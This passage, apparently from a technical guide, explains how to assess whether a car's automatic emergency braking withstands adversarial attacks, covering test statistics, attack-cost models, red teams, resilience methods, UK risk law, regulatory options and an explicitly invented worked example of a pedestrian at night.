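| Repair and ageing | Do the results apply to an older car? | tests with worn tyres, a replaced windscreen and refitted sensors | same limits, or a clear warning to the driver | tests of new cars only |
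| Reassessment | Does the evidence apply to the current software? | a list of changes, and a repeat of the worst known cases | no known case has become worse | results from an earlier version |

Published attacks can help the assessor choose tests, but some are stronger evidence than others. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) grades them on four levels. At level I, researchers have attacked a type of AI used in cars, but on an unrelated task such as face detection. At level II, the task is relevant to driving. At level III, researchers have shown the weakness on a vehicle or similar test platform, and at level IV, the weakness has affected a car on the road. A low level doesn't prove safety, because an attack can first appear on a real car without any earlier laboratory study.

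The five entry-point rows form ten pairs, few enough for the assessor to test at least one combined attack per pair. The most harmful settings from the single-attack tests are a sensible starting point, although a combined attack may be most effective with settings that seemed harmless on their own.

Repair and ageing can reduce the margin that protects a car from a brief attack. If worn tyres reduce the deceleration in the earlier example from 9 to 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 m instead of 10.7 m to stop from 50 km/h, and the tolerable delay falls from 0.43 s to 0.21 s. Replacing a windscreen or bumper can also leave a camera or radar slightly out of alignment.

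The assessor should reopen the case after a change to the model, the software or a sensor. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also recommend a new audit when attack techniques advance, even if the car hasn't changed. Updates that seem unrelated may matter too. Ruddle, Wooderson and Madzudzo (2022) point out in *Compliance Report* that new signal-processing software can make a monitoring system more sensitive to electromagnetic interference.

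Because repeating every test after every update would be impractical, the manufacturer can link each piece of evidence to the components it depends on. After each update, it can then rerun the tests that the change affects, along with the worst known cases. The assessment is complete when every row either meets its criterion or has an open doubt that a named person has accepted. It is complete only for one software version, a stated set of conditions and a stated attacker.

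### What a series of successful runs proves

Suppose AEB has the same probability p of failing in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent runs | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
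| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Repeated runs may provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If an assessor makes six runs in each of five conditions, and the condition alone determines the result, the 30 runs count as only five trials. The upper bound is then 45%.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those the assessor sampled. Suppose AEB always fails in 0.5% of the possible combinations of angle, light and pattern, and never fails in the others. An assessor who tries 300 random combinations has a 22% chance of seeing no failure and reporting a bound of 1%. That bound is correct for random combinations, but an attacker who buys the same model and tries 600 has a 95% chance of finding one that makes AEB fail, and can then use it every time.

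Noruzoliaee and Nazari (2025), in *Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)*, similarly distinguish attacks from natural hazards. Historical data can help estimate the probability of natural hazards because their patterns change relatively little, but attackers adapt, and nobody can list all their future methods.

### What can replace a failure rate

The assessor can start by stating an attacker budget, meaning the time, skill, equipment, access and number of rehearsals available to an attacker whom AEB must withstand. In the example above, an attacker who can try ten combinations has a 5% chance of finding one that works, compared with 95% for an attacker who can try 600. The factors in the threat analysis's points table are convenient for describing the budget.

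For attacks through the car's software and networks, SCORE automates part of this work. In *An autonomous vehicle in a connected environment*, Hutzler, Klaudel and colleagues describe how experts assign an abstract cost to each step of an attack. A model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a system, then finds the lowest-cost route to a harmful result. They applied SCORE to a model of a car with partly automated driving and required that sabotaging driver assistance have a cost of at least 80.

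Without monitoring, the cheapest route from the internet to the brake controller cost exactly 80. Monitoring the programs that connect the car to the outside raised the cost of that route to 110. But an attacker could also go through a dealership's diagnostic tool for 105, so the minimum rose by less than the first result suggests. (The individual steps that Hutzler and colleagues list for the dealership route add up to 100.)

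Monitoring also gave the attacker a new target, the fallback that cuts the car's communication with the outside world. Triggering it had an attack cost of only 50. This wouldn't switch AEB off, but it could keep an urgent correction from reaching the car. The attack cost of giving the perception software false data was 110, because the attacker had to compromise at least two sensors.

The costs are expert judgements, and a small change in one could move a route from acceptable to unacceptable. The model has seven starting points, but none is a person at the roadside who deceives the radar, camera or lidar. Hutzler and colleagues' results therefore cover only part of what an AEB assessor needs.

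Independent red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission, can look for weaknesses where no model exists. If two teams work separately, the overlap between their results helps show how thorough the search was. Suppose one finds eight weaknesses and the other six, with four in common. If all weaknesses are equally easy to find, there are about 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 in total, and since the teams have found ten, about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because some weaknesses are hard for everyone to find.

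A computer can search for the worst case much faster than people can on a track, especially if it has access to the neural network. The assessor must also check that the search works. Fernández Llorca and colleagues suggest making the disturbance stronger, which should make the attack succeed more often. A very strong disturbance should reduce the network to guessing. If it doesn't, the search is probably faulty, and its failure to find an attack is weak evidence that the car can resist one.

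A limit built into the design can hold regardless of the form an attack takes. For example, a simple program, separate from the perception software, could limit braking to 2.4 m/s² for 0.7 s unless two kinds of sensor support the request. A phantom that deceives only the camera could then slow the car by no more than 6 km/h each time. The assessor has to show that this small program works and that nobody can bypass it, which is easier than testing every possible phantom. But the limit also applies when only the camera detects a real pedestrian, so the assessor must count the collisions it would allow.

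### ResiCAV and the CyRes method

CyRes is a British method for keeping vehicles resilient while they are in use. Two projects backed by the government agency Innovate UK, ResiCAV and ResiCAV+, examined between 2020 and 2022 whether the car industry could adopt it. Maple, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *CyRes*, base the method on three principles:

- Increase the probability of detecting, understanding and acting on attacks.
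- Build significant differences into vehicles, so that one attack doesn't affect them all.
- Update the software continually.

The differences arise because mechanical parts usually fail in one car at a time, while identical software can fail in every car at once. They propose six quantities as evidence of resilience: the probability of detecting a threat, the probability of understanding it, the speed of the response, the time the threat takes to spread, the number of built-in differences and the frequency of updates.

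P(t) measures a fleet's performance during an attack, from 0 when no car works to 1 when every car works fully. Suppose a malicious update disables AEB in 40% of cars for six hours, and the manufacturer then restores it in half of the affected cars and takes another 18 hours to restore the rest. P(t) is 0.6 for the first six hours and 0.8 for the next 18. The lost performance is 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 18 = 6 hours per car, averaged over the fleet.

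Maple and colleagues define resilience as the integral of P(t) over the event, but this number grows if the event lasts longer. A fleet at 75% for 24 hours scores 18, while one at 75% for 48 hours scores 36, although the second outcome is worse. The integral of 1 − P(t), used in the example, avoids this problem, but a single average can still hide a dangerous failure in a few cars.

ResiCAV+ used braking as its test case, but Thales' *Prototype Tool Suite* (2022) describes a simulated anti-lock braking system rather than AEB. The tools record an unexpected event, simulate possible responses and send a tested change to the vehicle, within minutes if necessary. A distributed ledger, a shared record designed to prevent later alteration, stores the evidence for regulators and courts. Thales, a project partner, forecasts that Britain could achieve the full benefits in three years with an investment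 of £150 million.

A response within minutes could protect most of a fleet from a malicious update, but it would come too late for the first pedestrian at risk. AEB has only a fraction of a second to act, so the car itself must handle the first attack.

Ruddle and colleagues, who worked on the same project, also doubt that built-in differences between cars can protect against false signals from outside. A false radar echo can deceive two cars with different software if both radars measure it in the same way. They think unusual traffic behaviour is more likely to reveal such attacks than detection systems inside the car.

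Differences between cars may help more against adversarial patches. A patch usually works less well on networks other than the one it was designed for, so giving cars different networks could reduce the number of cars that one patch affects. But the manufacturer would have to test each network for safety. Ruddle and colleagues also warn of a conflict with type approval, which requires every car produced to match the approved type in the characteristics the rules cover.

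| | CyRes | SCORE | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | help a fleet detect, withstand and recover from attacks | find the cheapest attack route | judge whether evidence supports a claim |
| Main result | a record of events, decisions and updates | attack routes with their costs | an argument with its remaining doubts |
| Example | simulated anti-lock brakes | model of a partly automated car | development of a self-driving car |
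| Main gap for AEB | false signals from outside the car | roadside attacks on sensors | no list of attacks to consider |

The three methods are compatible. An assessor could use a SCORE result as evidence in an Assurance 2.0 argument, and use CyRes records to check whether the argument still holds once the cars are on the road.

### Reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable"

An assurance case also needs a rule for deciding when a manufacturer has done enough. The ResiCAV+ partners asked the law firm Burges Salmon how they could defend a braking system's security under the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable". The firm's report, Zenzic's *Cyber Resilience*, explains that this test comes from health and safety law. A company must take every practicable step to reduce a risk unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate. The company must prove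 that it met the test, and more than 90% of prosecutions under the law end in conviction.

Type approval doesn't require this test, and as a matter of policy British regulators haven't applied it to car design. The lawyers nevertheless think that a manufacturer could defend its choices more easily if it followed the same five steps:

| Step | Evidence for a braking system |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks | known threats and an estimate for new ones |
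| Assess the cost of each measure | money, time and effort |
| Compare costs and benefits | reasons for rejecting any measure as grossly disproportionate |
| Choose and apply measures | proof that the chosen combination reduces the risk most |
| Monitor | data from vehicles, and changes when new risks appear |

The comparison in the third step is difficult because nobody knows how likely an attack is. Suppose an extra sensor check costs £20 per car, or £10 million for 500,000 cars, and would prevent a successful attack campaign that would kill 20 people. If the company values each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £40 million multiplied by the probability of the campaign. If a cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit, the company may reject the check at a probability of 5%, where the benefit is £2 million, but must fit it at 10%, where the benefit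 is £4 million.

No existing data could reliably distinguish 5% from 10%, and the law doesn't define the factor of three. Ruddle and colleagues hope the reports that manufacturers must make under UN R155 will improve such estimates, provided manufacturers share the relevant data. Until then, the assessor should state the probability at which the decision would change, rather than present one estimate as fact.

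The two ResiCAV+ reports also differ on what the test requires. According to Zenzic's legal report, a company must choose a more effective alternative if its cost isn't grossly disproportionate. Ruddle and colleagues, citing that report, write of a more "cost effective" alternative. The legal report is the better guide to the law. The two rules can lead to different choices, because a cost-effective measure can still leave much more risk than a more expensive one.

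### Fixed attack tests or audited processes

UN R155 contains no fixed attack tests for AEB. One possible reform would add such tests to type approval. For example, a test could show the car a standard image of a pedestrian and require it not to brake hard. The alternative is to rely on audits of how the manufacturer finds and corrects weaknesses.

Fixed tests would set the same minimum requirement for every car and let buyers compare results. The lawyers' report describes compliance with type approval as a strong defence against claims about a car's design, so fixed tests would also have legal weight. If approval includes no attack test, manufacturers have less reason to run a demanding one.

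Specialists also see a need for better criteria. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and identified seven demands, including more comprehensive testing criteria and effective defences against current attacks. Without common criteria, two companies can both report that a car passed its security tests and mean different things. The survey concerns cars with more automation than AEB alone, and 59% of participants worked at research institutes, so it is limited evidence about AEB manufacturers.

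The argument against fixed tests is that they go out of date quickly and encourage engineers to prepare for the test rather than the danger. Ruddle and colleagues argue that prescriptive rules suit simple systems whose technology changes slowly, and that nobody can write a test for unforeseen behaviour. The traffic-sign study illustrates another problem. Most of the published sticker methods had no effect on production cars, so a fixed test using them might have passed most of the cars without showing how they would respond to a pattern designed for their own networks.

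Audits have weaknesses too. A manufacturer can follow a sound process and still produce a vulnerable car. Ruddle and colleagues accept that judging whether evidence supports a broad safety goal is harder than checking a test result. Participants in the project's workshops also doubted that the industry could train enough specialists.

The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) describes current vehicle tests as black-box checks of minimum safety. It recommends testing for weaknesses specific to AI and examining the supply chain, while accepting that testing can never rule out accidents. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, several of whom work at the same centre, propose audits that include attacks. The auditor would check the model's design and test both its robustness within the whole system and any defences. The auditor would be independent and have confidential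 access to the model in order to study the worst case.

They want to keep the tests secret so that manufacturers can't tune their models to pass them. But there is no agreement on how much an attacker should be allowed to change an image in these tests, and finding backdoors reliably is still an unsolved problem.

A workable compromise would be for regulators to publish limits on impact speed and false braking, but test cars against a confidential set of attacks that changes every year. EU rules for automated driving already come close to this approach. They set requirements across a range of conditions without limiting the possible test cases, and they let authorities retest cars after they go on sale. Manufacturers would find secret tests harder to challenge, so regulators should publish each set of attacks once it is no longer in use.

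### An illustrative example: a pedestrian at night

All the test results in this example are invented. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road at night approaches an adult pedestrian who is crossing. AEB normally starts braking 16.7 m from the pedestrian and slows the car at 9 m/s².

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | AEB never hits the pedestrian at more than 10 km/h |
| Attacker budget | one expert, one month, a car of the same model to practise on, printed patterns on clothing, no access to the target car |
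| Runs without a pattern | 60 runs, no contact; upper bound 4.9% |
| Runs with random patterns | 30 runs, no contact; upper bound 9.5% |
| Runs with computed patterns, random conditions | 60 runs, no contact; upper bound 4.9% |
| Red team's worst case | camera loses the pedestrian for 0.6 s; contact in 9 of 10 runs, at about 24 km/h |
| Supplier evidence | auditor had access to the network; source of 2% of training labels unknown |
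| Open doubts | worn tyres, wet roads, an attack on the radar at the same time |
| Decision | claim rejected |

The 60 runs in random conditions showed no sign of the problem. The red team's single worst case is still enough to reject the claim, because it is within the attacker budget and works repeatedly.

The manufacturer then changes the software so that the car brakes gently, at 2.4 m/s², when only the radar detects an obstacle. In the worst case, the car now slows slightly during the 0.6 s gap. By calculation, it has 8.8 m left when full braking begins and needs 8.6 m, so it stops about 16 cm short of the pedestrian. A small delay in the brakes would use up that margin. At 45 km/h, the calculated margin is 1.1 m.

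The change also affects false braking. In 300 harmless approaches, the car never brakes hard, which gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of hard false braking in approaches like these. It brakes gently 12 times for metal objects on or beside the road, but none of these events causes a collision with a car following 1.2 s behind. The assessor also places a second pedestrian on the road five seconds after each attack, and AEB stops the car in all 30 runs.

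The assessor accepts a narrower claim, for speeds up to 45 km/h, provided the red team repeats its search on the new software and finds nothing worse. The claim for 50 km/h stays open until track runs confirm the 16 cm margin with worn tyres and slower brakes. The manufacturer must trace or replace the labels of unknown origin. The assessor will reopen the case if the network, radar or braking software changes, or if someone publishes a stronger attack.
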